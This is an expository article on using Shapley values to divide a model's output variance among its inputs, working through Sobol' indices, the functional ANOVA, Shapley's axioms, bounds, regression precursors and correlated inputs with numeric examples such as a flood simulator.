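# Shapley values for dividing a function's variance among its inputs, and their use in explaining machine-learning predictions

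## Variance, sensitivity analysis and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen used it to divide the variance of a computer model's output among the model's uncertain inputs. (The "Owen value" and "Shapley-Owen value" of game theory refer to a different person, Guillermo Owen.) Machine-learning researchers instead use the rule to attribute a single prediction of a model to its inputs.

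### What sensitivity analysis is for

Engineers and scientists often study a system through a simulator, a program that takes a list of inputs and computes an output. In *Sobol' Indices*, Owen (2016) gives examples of programs that compute the lift and drag of an aircraft wing, project the climate, and predict the effects of a malaria eradication strategy. Usually nobody can write the whole calculation as a formula, so it exists only as code, which is often slow to run.

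The people who run a simulator seldom know its inputs exactly. One of Owen's examples is a simplified model of a river behind a dyke, with eight inputs that include the largest flow of the year, the roughness of the river bed, the water levels upstream and downstream, and the height of the dyke. Each input has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The flow, for example, lies between 500 and 3,000 cubic metres per second, and the dyke is 7 to 9 metres high. If an analyst draws the inputs at random many times and runs the model on each draw, the outputs, such as the overflow in metres or the yearly cost in euros, will vary. Sensitivity analysis tries to trace that variation back to the inputs. The analyst can use it to decide which input to measure more carefully and which ones matter so little that they can stay at a fixed value.

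An older approach measures how fast the output changes as one input moves slightly away from a particular setting of the inputs. This rate is a partial derivative. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, calls this local sensitivity and contrasts it with global sensitivity, which concerns the function over the whole range of its inputs. The two can differ greatly. For example, when the river is low, raising the dyke by a centimetre doesn't change the output, so the local sensitivity to dyke height is zero, although dyke height may matter a great deal over all the years that the model covers.

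### Explained variance

Let the output be Y = f(X), where X = (X₁, …, X_d) is the list of inputs and f is deterministic, so all the randomness in Y comes from the inputs. The variance of Y, written σ², is the average squared distance of Y from its mean.

A toy simulator illustrates the definitions. It computes flood damage, in millions of euros, from two inputs, river flow and dyke height. Each input is low or high with probability one half, independently of the other. A low flow causes no damage at either dyke height. A high flow causes damage of 6 with a low dyke and 2 with a high one. The four equally likely outputs are therefore 6, 2, 0 and 0, with mean 2 and variance (16 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.

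Suppose the analyst learns the flow but not the dyke height. The best prediction of the damage, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is the conditional expectation: the mean output over all the cases that agree with what the analyst knows. For a high flow this is 4, the mean of 6 and 2. For a low flow it is 0. The prediction itself varies with the flow, and its variance is 4. That is the explained variance of the flow. In general, for any subset u of the inputs, with X_u standing for the inputs in that subset,

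explained variance of u = var(E[f(X) | X_u]).

Knowing only the dyke height, the analyst would predict 3 for a low dyke and 1 for a high one, so dyke height explains a variance of 1. With no inputs known, the prediction is always 2 and explains none of the variance. With both known, the prediction is exact and explains the full variance of 6.

What a subset of inputs leaves unexplained is the variance that remains after the analyst learns them, averaged over the values they might take. The law of total variance states that the two parts add up:

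var(Y) = var(E[Y | X_u]) + E[var(Y | X_u)].

In the toy simulator, a high flow leaves the outputs 6 and 2, with variance 4, and a low flow leaves no variance. The average remaining variance is therefore 2, which adds to the explained variance of 4 to give the total variance of 6. This total is fixed, and learning another input cannot increase the average squared error of the best prediction, so the explained variance never falls.

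In the toy example, the flow alone explains 4 units of variance and the dyke alone explains 1, but together they explain 6. The extra unit is explained only when both are known.

### The functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) shows where that unit sits. It splits a function of independent inputs into a constant, one term for each single input, one for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together. For two inputs there are four terms, which one builds in order:

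- f₀ = E[Y], the overall mean;
- f₁(x₁) = E[Y | X₁ = x₁] − f₀, the shift in the prediction on learning the first input;
- f₂(x₂) = E[Y | X₂ = x₂] − f₀, the same for the second input;
- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂), whatever is left.

For the toy simulator, with flow as the first input and dyke height as the second, the terms come out as follows.

| Flow | Dyke | Damage | f₀ | f₁ (flow) | f₂ (dyke) | f₁₂ (joint) |
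|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 6 | 2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| high | high | 2 | 2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| low | low | 0 | 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| low | high | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

The joint term, which statisticians call an interaction, exists because the dyke matters only when the flow is high. The three varying terms have variances of 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, so the missing unit comes from flow and dyke acting jointly.

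The variances add because the terms are uncorrelated. As the table shows, each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. When the flow is high, for instance, the joint term is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The product of the flow term and the joint term also averages to zero, because with the flow fixed, the flow term is constant and the joint term averages to zero over the dyke height. The same argument covers any two different terms of any function, because at least one input appears in only one of them, and averaging over that input first makes the product zero. The argument requires the inputs to be independent. If high dykes tended to stand along high-flow rivers, fixing the flow would change the odds of a high dyke, and the joint term would no longer average to zero over the dyke height.

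The same recipe works for d inputs, and Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, describes it as a recursion. The term for a subset u is f minus the terms of all the smaller subsets inside u, averaged over the inputs outside u. This gives 2^d terms, one of them the constant. The variance of the term for u is the variance component σ²_u, the part of the output variance due to the inputs in u acting jointly, beyond what smaller subsets account for. The components sum to σ². The explained variance of u is the sum of the components of u and every subset inside it, so flow and dyke together explain 4 + 1 + 1.

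Owen traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 study by Fisher and Mackenzie of how potato varieties respond to manure, and illustrates it with a made-up table of yields for three fertilizers and four varieties. The mean yield is 123.0 kilograms. The third fertilizer adds 19.4 on average and the fourth variety adds 13.3, but the plot that combines them yields only 145.0. This is 10.7 less than the sum of the three numbers, and the shortfall is the interaction in that cell.

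Owen credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending the decomposition from tables to functions of continuous inputs. Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, was about a family of sample averages, not simulators. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' independently reached the same decomposition in 1969 by building each term from simple functions, whereas Hoeffding had broken the original function into pieces. Sobol' made it a tool for sensitivity analysis in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), which appeared in English in 1993.

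### First-order and total indices

A function of eight inputs has 255 variance components, too many for anyone to read. Sobol' condensed them into two numbers for each input.

The first-order index of an input is the variance it explains on its own, which for independent inputs is just its own component. In the toy simulator, the index is 4 for the flow and 1 for the dyke. Prieur, in *Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis with Dependent Inputs*, recommends this index to an analyst who can pin down only one input and wants the largest expected reduction in the output's variance.

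The total index of an input is the variance that remains, on average, once the analyst knows every other input. By the law of total variance, it equals σ² minus the variance that all the other inputs together explain. For the flow that is 6 − 1 = 5, and for the dyke 6 − 4 = 2. When the inputs are independent, it is also the sum of every variance component that involves the input. An analyst can ignore an input whose total index is small. For groups of inputs, Sobol' proved that if the analyst fixes the group at a randomly drawn value, then with probability at least one half the resulting mean squared error is below three times the group's total index.

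Many authors divide both indices by σ² and report fractions, but these fractions are not shares of a whole. The first-order indices leave out every interaction. In the toy simulator they add up to 5 out of 6. One of Sobol' own test functions is a product of eight factors, each depending on one input. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. As fractions, the first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two strong inputs and 0.021 for each of the six weak ones. They sum to about 0.78, so more than a fifth of the variance comes from inputs acting together. The gap can be much larger. Sobol' imagines a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements and whose output depends mostly on compounds containing both. Each element then has a small first-order index, and the component of the pair is large.

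Total indices, by contrast, can add up to more than the total variance, because they count an interaction once for every input in it. In the toy simulator, the unit of variance that the flow and the dyke produce jointly counts toward both of their total indices, so the indices sum to 7 when the variance is 6. The size of the excess depends on the output chosen. In Owen's estimates for the river model, from 100,000 runs, the eight total indices sum to about 1.00 as fractions of the variance when the output is the overflow in metres, which is close to a plain sum of heights and levels. They sum to about 1.18 when the output is the yearly cost, which jumps as soon as the water passes the top of the dyke. Whether it does depends on several inputs at once.

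*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) presents this as a normalization problem that can make it hard to judge which of two inputs is more important. For example, let three independent inputs each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f = 2X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃. The variance components are 4 for X₁, 1 for X₂ and 4 for the interaction between X₂ and X₃. X₁ ranks above X₂ by first-order index, 4 to 1, but X₂ ranks above X₁ by total index, 5 to 4. Both rankings are valid, but they count the interaction differently, and the functional ANOVA has no rule for dividing it between the inputs.

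### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

Game theory has a method for dividing a total among the players who produce it. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that gives every group u of them a number val(u), the amount that the group can secure by itself. The empty group gets zero, and the total to be divided is val(everyone). Lloyd Shapley called this rule the characteristic function, but when the players are the inputs of a model, it is usually called the value function. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) notes that a single number per group makes sense only if the players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely, as they can with money. Variance meets the first condition because every input's contribution is in the same squared units.

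Shapley's answer, from 1953, can be pictured as players entering a room one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player changes the value of the group in the room by some amount on entering. The player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders.

Shapley's own smallest example has two players, one with a left glove and one with a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. Whoever joins second adds the whole dollar, so each player's average over the two orders is 50 cents. If the left glove alone could sell for 20 cents, its owner would add 20 cents when joining first and a dollar when joining second, an average of 60 cents. The owner of the right glove would add nothing when first and 80 cents when second, an average of 40 cents. With two players, each always gets what they could get alone, plus an equal share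 of the rest.

Listing orders becomes tedious quickly, since ten players have more than three and a half million of them. But a player's contribution depends only on who is already in the room and not on the order in which they came, so one can group the orders by that set. For player j among d players,

φ_j = (1/d) × the sum, over all groups u without j, of [val(u ∪ {j}) − val(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|),

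where |u| is the size of the group and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size that the other players can form. The weights are probabilities. Player j is equally likely to come in at any of the d positions, and given the position, every group of the right size is equally likely to be there already.

With three players, the weights are no longer all equal. Owen borrows an example from the Bank for International Settlements in which A, B and C would each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone, A and B together 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. Player C adds 4 million when joining no one (weight 1/3), 6 million when joining A (weight 1/6), 7 million when joining B (weight 1/6) and 6 million when joining A and B together (weight 1/3). The weighted sum, which is C's Shapley value, is 5.5 million. The same calculation gives A 4.5 million and B 5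 million, and the three values add up to the full 15 million.

An average over random orders could look like one arbitrary choice among many. The case for it is that Shapley derived it from four conditions, or axioms, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call "very compelling":

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to val(everyone).
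- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, their values in the combined game are the sums of their values in the separate ones.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. In a game that pays a fixed sum when every member of a certain group is present, and nothing otherwise, the players outside the group are dummies and get zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they divide the sum equally. Every game is a sum of games of this kind, some possibly with negative payments, so additivity determines the division in every game.

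Two examples in Serrano (2007), *Cooperative Games*, show that the dummy axiom concerns a player's contributions, not its size. Both use a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes win. If two parties have 48 seats each and four have one each, a one-seat party can turn a losing group into a winning one, and its Shapley value is a tenth of the total power. If the seats are instead split 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1, a one-seat party can never do this, and its Shapley value is zero.

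Additivity is the axiom most open to doubt. Serrano gives it the least normative weight of the four and regards it as a mathematical convenience. Its use for variance is also limited, because it applies to sums of value functions, not sums of models. The explained variance of f + g generally differs from the sum of the explained variances of f and g, so adding the Shapley values of two simulators does not generally give those of their sum. However, the formula does not depend on additivity. Serrano reports a 1985 theorem by Young that derives the same formula after replacing additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a player whose contributions to every group are the same in two games receive the same value in both.

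The Shapley value can be applied to a simulator by treating its inputs as the players and setting val(u) to the variance explained by the inputs in u. Owen made this choice in 2014 and worked out the resulting values for independent inputs, which *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* later named Shapley effects. SHAP values use a different value function and divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares the two approaches, and Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) arrange such value functions on a scale from those that describe a single case to those that describe the whole distribution.

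How should we divide the variance of an output among its inputs, whether or not those inputs are independent? Do the resulting shares help a person understand why a model made one particular prediction?

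## Dividing the variance among independent inputs

When the inputs are independent, there is a short formula for the Shapley values of the game in which each group of inputs earns its explained variance. Owen (2014) derived it in *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value*. The Shapley effect of input j is

φ_j = the sum, over all subsets u that contain j, of σ²_u / |u|,

where σ²_u is the variance component of u and |u| is the number of inputs in u. An input keeps all of its own component, half of each component that it shares with one other input, a third of each component that it shares with two others, and so on. With three inputs, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains, each effect is the input's own index plus an equal share of the interactions:

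φ₁ = σ²₁ + (σ²₁₂ + σ²₁₃)/2 + σ²₁₂₃/3.

In the toy flood simulator, the components were 4 for the flow, 1 for the dyke and 1 for the two jointly. The flow therefore gets 4.5 and the dyke 1.5, which add up to the variance of 6.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) defines Shapley effects using each group's closed Sobol' index, which is the variance the group explains divided by σ². The effects are therefore fractions that sum to one.

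### An example with three inputs

Let f = X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃, where the inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of f is 0. Learning X₁ shifts the best prediction of f by X₁, and learning X₂ shifts it by X₂, because the product 2X₂X₃ averages to 0 over the unknown X₃. Learning X₃ alone doesn't shift the prediction, because the product also averages to 0 over X₂. The whole product is therefore the joint term of X₂ and X₃, with variance 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. The variance components are 1 for X₁, 1 for X₂, 4 for the pair X₂ and X₃, and 0 for every other subset, so the total variance is 6.

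| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 + 4/2 = 3 | 5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 4/2 = 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The first-order indices sum to a third of the variance, and the total indices sum to well over all of it. Only the Shapley effects sum to the variance itself, 6. The three measures also assign quite different values to X₃. Its first-order index is zero, as it would be if f did not contain X₃, yet fixing X₃ at zero would remove two thirds of the variance.

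The table lists the six orders in which the inputs can enter, to check the effects against the definition of the Shapley value. Each entry is the increase in explained variance when that input enters. The explained variances are 1 for X₁ alone, 1 for X₂ alone, 0 for X₃ alone, 2 for X₁ and X₂, 1 for X₁ and X₃, 5 for X₂ and X₃, and 6 for all three.

| Order of entry | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
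| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X₃ adds 4 if X₂ is already known and nothing otherwise. X₂ comes before X₃ in half of the orders, so X₃ adds 2 on average.

If the coefficient of X₁ is 2 instead of 1, f becomes the function from section 1 whose first-order and total indices ranked X₁ and X₂ in opposite orders. Its Shapley effects are 4, 3 and 2, which sum to the variance of 9, so X₁ ranks above X₂.

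### Why each component splits equally

The proof breaks the game into simpler games, one for each variance component.

1. When the inputs are independent, the explained variance of a group is the sum of the components of all the subsets inside it. In the example, X₂ and X₃ together explain 1 + 0 + 4 = 5.
2. For each subset u, define a small game that pays σ²_u to any group containing all of u, and nothing to any other group. For the pair X₂ and X₃, this game pays 4 to the group {X₂, X₃} and to the group of all three inputs, and zero to the rest. By step 1, adding up the small games gives the original game.
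3. As section 1 explained for games of this kind, the inputs outside u are dummies and get zero, and by symmetry and efficiency those inside u divide the payment equally. Each input in u therefore gets σ²_u / |u|.
4. By additivity, an input's Shapley value in the original game is the sum of its values in the small games. That sum is the formula.

Game theorists call the kind of game in step 2 a unanimity game when the payment is 1. Here, the small game for u is the explained-variance game of the ANOVA term f_u on its own. For example, someone who knows X₂ but not X₃ can do no better than predict zero for 2X₂X₃, while someone who knows both can predict it exactly.

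Averaging over random orders gives the same result without the axioms. As inputs are added one by one, the component σ²_u is explained when the last member of u is added. Each member of u is equally likely to be last, so each is credited with the component in a fraction 1/|u| of the orders. The equal split depends only on which inputs the component needs, and whether that is a good reason to give them equal credit is a matter of interpretation, not proof.

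Only step 1 relies on the inputs being independent. If they are dependent, explained variance still defines a game with Shapley values, but the ANOVA components no longer give those values.

An analyst could instead define the value of u as the variance that remains on average when the inputs outside u are known, E[var(f(X) | X_−u)], where X_−u stands for those inputs. For a single input, this is the total index. Owen and Prieur report Song, Nelson and Staum's result that this rule gives the same Shapley values. The new value of u is σ² minus the variance explained by the inputs outside u, so what an input adds in one order under the new rule is what it adds in the reverse order under the old one. Averaging over all orders removes the difference. In the example, X₃ adds 0 under the old rule in the order X₁, X₃, X₂. Under the new rule it adds 4 in that order, as it does under the old rule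 in the order X₂, X₃, X₁.

### Bounds from the Sobol' indices

An input's first-order index is what it adds when it enters first. Its total index is what it adds when it enters last, after all the others. When it enters somewhere in between, it adds the components of every subset that consists of the input itself and inputs already in the room. The more inputs are already there, the more such subsets there are, and no component is negative. An input's contribution therefore never shrinks as the group it joins grows, and its average over all orders must lie between the two extremes:

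first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index.

Owen describes the Shapley value as lying between the two indices. For an input that does not interact with any other, such as X₁ in the example, the Shapley value and both indices are equal.

The same argument applies beyond variance. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, recall that one can write any game as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The weights, known as the Möbius transform, come from adding and subtracting the values of groups. A single player's weight is what the player earns alone, a pair's weight is val({i, j}) − val({i}) − val({j}), and in general

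m(u) = the sum, over all subsets v of u, of (−1)^(|u| − |v|) × val(v).

The proof also works with m(u) in place of σ²_u, so a player's Shapley value in any game is the sum of m(u)/|u| over the groups u that contain the player. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) defines a totally monotone game as one in which no m(u) is negative. The explained-variance game for independent inputs is totally monotone because its weights are variances. Owen's bracket holds for every totally monotone game, with the two indices replaced by what a player earns alone and what the player adds to all the others.

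If a game is not totally monotone, a player's Shapley value can lie outside the range between what the player adds when joining first and when joining last. In the example from the Bank for International Settlements in section 1, A, B and C each earned 4 million francs alone, the pairs earned 9, 10 and 11 million, and all three together earned 15 million. The weights are 4 for each player, 1 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. The weight for all three is 15 − (9 + 10 + 11) + (4 + 4 + 4) = −3, which is negative, so the game is not totally monotone. A adds 4 million when joining first or last, but 5 or 6 million when joining second, so A's Shapley value is 4.5 million.

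Plischke, Borgonovo and Rabitti (2022) show in *Sensitivity Analysis with Shapley Effects* that, for variance, the upper bound on the Shapley effect can be lowered to the mean of the first-order and total indices. That mean counts half of every interaction involving the input, while the Shapley effect counts half of an interaction between two inputs and less than half of a larger one. The effect equals the mean if the function has no interactions among three or more inputs, as in the example, where X₂ gets (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and X₃ gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

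Even with larger interactions, the mean of an input's first-order and total indices can closely approximate its Shapley effect. The Sobol' test function from section 1, a product of eight factors, has interactions of every size. Each of its two strong inputs has a first-order index of 0.329 and a total index of 0.497, as fractions of the variance. The mean of these indices is 0.413, and the Shapley effect is 0.410. Each of the six weak inputs has a Shapley effect of 0.030, and the eight effects sum to one.

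The bounds are useful because, as Owen points out, Sobol' indices are easier to compute than Shapley values. In Owen's estimates for the river model, the total indices for the yearly cost are 0.48 for the flow, 0.25 for the roughness of the river bed, 0.23 for the downstream water level and 0.17 for the dyke height, with the other four inputs below 0.04. The eight indices sum to about 1.18, which exceeds the true total by 0.18. Each interaction contributes to this excess, and its contribution is split equally among the inputs involved, of which there are at least two. The total index of a single input can therefore exceed its Shapley effect by at most half of 0.18, or 0.09. This puts the Shapley effect of the flow between 0.39 and 0.48 of the variance. No other input's Shapley effect can exceed 0.25, so the bounds are enough to show that the flow is the most important input by this measure.

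When the output is the overflow in metres, the excess is close to zero, and the total indices are good approximations of the Shapley effects: 0.35 for the flow, 0.28 for the dyke height, 0.19 for the downstream level and 0.14 for the roughness. The bracket is less informative when interactions dominate. For X₃ in the example, it only places the effect between 0 and 4, out of a variance of 6.

### Forerunners in regression

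Statisticians working on linear regression averaged over orders long before 2014. A regression predicts an outcome, such as a person's wage, from a weighted sum of explanatory variables, and R² is the fraction of the outcome's variance that the fitted equation explains. When the variables are correlated, the gain in R² from adding one of them depends on which others are already in the equation. Suppose years of schooling alone give an R² of 0.5, a test score alone gives 0.4, and both together give 0.6. Schooling adds 0.5 if it comes first but 0.2 if it comes second.

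In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging such gains over all orders. In this case schooling gets 0.35 and the test score 0.25, which add up to 0.6. This is the Shapley value with R² as the value function, and statisticians call it the LMG measure, after the trio's initials. According to *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016), neither the 1980 work nor a related 1987 paper by Kruskal explicitly mentions the connection with Shapley. Lipovetsky and Conklin used the Shapley value by name in 2001.

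The schooling example also shows that the bracket can fail when inputs are correlated. Each variable receives a smaller share of the variance than it explains alone, because much of the variance the two explain is the same. The Möbius weight of the pair is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3.

*Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit* (Huettner and Sunder, 2012) illustrates how the regression method treats interactions, using a study of German wages. An equation for the logarithm of hourly pay, fitted to 850 men, had an R² of 0.501. The researchers divided it with Guillermo Owen's "Owen value", a variant of the Shapley value that uses only those orders in which the members of each group of related variables enter one after another. The group made up of schooling, a cognitive test score and the product of the two received 33.2% of the R², more than any other group. Schooling received 21.9%,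 the test score 3.0% and the product 8.3%. The product has its own share because the researchers entered it in the equation as a separate variable.

A simulator has no such list of terms. In Art Owen's game, the players are the inputs themselves, and the explained variance comes from the best prediction of any form, linear or not. The explained variance therefore includes any interactions in f, and the formula assigns them to the inputs. In the running example, the best linear prediction of X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃ from the three inputs is X₁ + X₂, with an R² of one third. The LMG measure gives X₁ and X₂ a sixth of the variance each and X₃ nothing. It leaves the other two thirds unassigned, even though f has no random error.

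The two methods agree when f is linear and the inputs are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues note that R² then equals explained variance divided by σ². Owen and Prieur show that, in this case, an input with coefficient β and variance s² has a Shapley effect of β²s². Measuring the input in centimetres instead of metres doesn't change its effect, because the coefficient shrinks as the variance grows. More generally, if f is a sum of separate functions of independent inputs, each input's effect is the variance of its own function. *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models* (Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti, 2024) derives a closed formula for a Shapley index in statistical models with this additive form.

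The averaging predates Owen's work, which added a value function that applies to any function with finite variance, as well as the formula and bounds that relate the resulting shares to the variance components and indices that sensitivity analysts already used.

### A different variance game

Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari use a different game to measure how much each asset contributes to the risk of a portfolio. The portfolio's return is the sum S of the returns X₁, …, X_d on its assets. In their variance game, the value of a group u of assets is the variance of the group's total return, var(∑_{i∈u} X_i), rather than the variance it explains.

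The Shapley values turn out to be very simple. When asset i joins a group, the variance of the group's return rises by var(X_i) plus twice the covariance of X_i with each asset already there. Any other asset comes before i in half of the orders, so the average over all orders includes each covariance once. The result is var(X_i) plus the covariances of X_i with all the other assets, which is

φ_i = cov(X_i, S).

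To compute each asset's share of the variance, the investor needs only the covariances between pairs of assets, not a separate value for each of the 2^d groups. If the returns are independent, asset i's share is var(X_i), which is also the Shapley effect of X_i on S.

In the variance game, if the investor merges two assets into one fund, the fund's share is the sum of their two shares. Shapley effects, which divide explained variance, lack this property, so the shares can depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. For f = X₁X₂X₃, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, each input gets a third of the variance. If the analyst treats X₁ and X₂ as a single input with two parts, that input gets half of the variance rather than the two thirds that X₁ and X₂ get in total as separate inputs.

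The larger difference appears when the returns depend on one another. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give the example of two assets with X₂ = −2X₁ and var(X₁) = 1. The portfolio return S = −X₁ has variance 1. Each asset's share is its covariance with S, which is −1 for the first asset and 2 for the second. The negative share makes sense as a measure of risk, because the first asset offsets part of the second's variation and reduces the portfolio's variance from 4 to 1.

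It would be hard to interpret as a measure of what each input explains. Each return determines the other, so knowing one is enough to predict S exactly. Each return explains the full variance of 1 when it enters first and adds nothing when it enters second, so each has a Shapley effect of one half. Shapley effects are never negative, because learning another input never reduces the explained variance.

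## Dividing the variance when inputs depend on one another

The assumption that inputs are independent is convenient but often false. Water levels along a river rise together, engineers rule out combinations of design settings that would be unsafe or too expensive, and almost every pair of variables in observational data is correlated. When inputs are dependent, the functional ANOVA no longer splits the variance, but explained variance can still be divided among the inputs.

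### What happens to the ANOVA

Let f = 2X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r = 0.5. The variance of f is 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 7. The best prediction of either input is r times the other, so the best prediction of f is 2X₁ + 0.5X₁ = 2.5X₁ when only X₁ is known, and X₂ + 2 × 0.5X₂ = 2X₂ when only X₂ is known.

If these predictions serve as the single-input terms, as in section 1, the joint term must be −0.5X₁ − X₂ for the terms to sum to f. Owen and Prieur work through this case with general coefficients. The three terms have variances of 6.25, 4 and 1.75, which add up to 12, whereas the variance of f is 7. The joint term is also nonzero even though f has no interaction.

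Stone and later Hooker developed a generalized ANOVA with a weaker requirement. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality, but the terms for X₁ and X₂ may be correlated with each other. In the example this gives the terms 2X₁ and X₂ and no joint term, which describes f sensibly. Turning the terms into importances is harder, because the analyst must also divide their covariance between the inputs. One way is to credit each input with the covariance between its term and the output. At r = 0.5 this gives 5 to X₁ and 2 to X₂. At r = −0.8 the variance of f is only 1.8, and the credits are 2.4 and −0.6. Owen and Prieur object that an input that f ignores would get zero and so rank above X₂, which f uses.

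Their other objection is that the generalized ANOVA may not be available at all. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), by Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, requires a positive constant M such that, for every subset u of the inputs,

p(x) ≥ M × p(x_u) × p(x_−u),

where p is the probability density and x_−u stands for the inputs outside u. In words, no combination of values may be too much rarer than it would be if the two groups were independent. Correlated Gaussians fail this condition. At r = 0.5, the density at X₁ = 3 and X₂ = −3 is about one seven-thousandth of what independence would give, and the ratio keeps falling toward zero further out, so no M works. The condition also fails whenever some combinations are impossible, for example if X₁ can never exceed X₂.

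This second objection is weaker now than it was in 2017. It concerns one sufficient condition, and *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) had already computed generalized terms for correlated Gaussians. *ANOVA-boosting for Random Fourier Features* (2024) cites existence results that need only a geometric condition on the set of possible inputs. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023), Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues proved that a unique decomposition exists if no group of inputs determines another and a matrix built from the strongest partial correlations between groups is positive definite.

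*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), gives an exact decomposition for categorical inputs under any dependence. It also applies when some combinations of input values are impossible, although the decomposition is then no longer unique. Their *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives an explicit construction for continuous inputs on a bounded box, provided the density stays between two positive bounds. These results do not eliminate negative credits, which appeared in the earlier example even though its decomposition was well behaved.

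### Why explained variance still works

Shapley effects require only a number for each group of inputs, not a decomposition of f. That number, var(E[f(X) | X_u]), exists for any joint distribution of the inputs as long as f has finite variance. In 2016, Song, Nelson and Staum recommended Shapley effects for dependent inputs and gave an algorithm for estimating them. Owen and Prieur then argued for this use on conceptual grounds.

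Even when inputs depend on one another, no share can be negative, because learning another input never reduces the explained variance (section 2), and the shares sum to σ² by the efficiency axiom. However, the formula σ²_u / |u| and the result that each share lies between the input's first-order and total indices both require independence.

### Two correlated inputs

With two inputs, each enters first in one order and second in the other. The effect of X₁ is therefore

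φ₁ = ½ × [val(X₁) + σ² − val(X₂)].

For f = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and correlation r, X₁ alone explains (b₁ + r b₂)² and X₂ alone explains (b₂ + r b₁)². The difference between these is (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − r²), so as a fraction of the variance,

share of X₁ = ½ × [1 + (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − r²)/σ²], where σ² = b₁² + b₂² + 2r b₁b₂.

The formula also holds for non-Gaussian inputs whenever the best prediction of each input from the other is a straight line with slope r. Owen and Prieur derive an equivalent result for a family of correlated uniform inputs.

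For b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1, the results for X₁ are as follows.

| r | Variance of f | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.625 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.25 | 3 | 4.625 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 8.41 | 0.76 | 4.585 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.50 |

As r rises from 0 to 1, the share of X₁ falls from 0.80 to one half, because knowing either input comes closer to knowing both. At r = −0.5, in the first row of the table, a high X₂ raises f directly but also makes a low X₁ more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. X₂ alone then explains none of the variance, and the share of X₁ rises to 0.875. Owen and Prieur describe the share in this linear case as moving steadily toward one half as the size of the correlation grows, which is right for positive r with coefficients of the same sign but not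 for the first row.

The shape of f matters too. Owen and Prieur also derive the shares for f = exp(b₁X₁ + b₂X₂). With the same coefficients, X₁'s share rises from 0.68 at r = 0 to 0.73 at r = 0.8, then drops quickly to one half at r = 1.

The table also shows that the order of the two indices can reverse. When r is positive, the first-order index is larger because, when X₁ enters first, its contribution includes what it reveals about X₂. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use the term "sandwich effect" for the Shapley effect lying between the two indices, whichever is larger. This always happens with two inputs because the Shapley effect is then the mean of the two indices.

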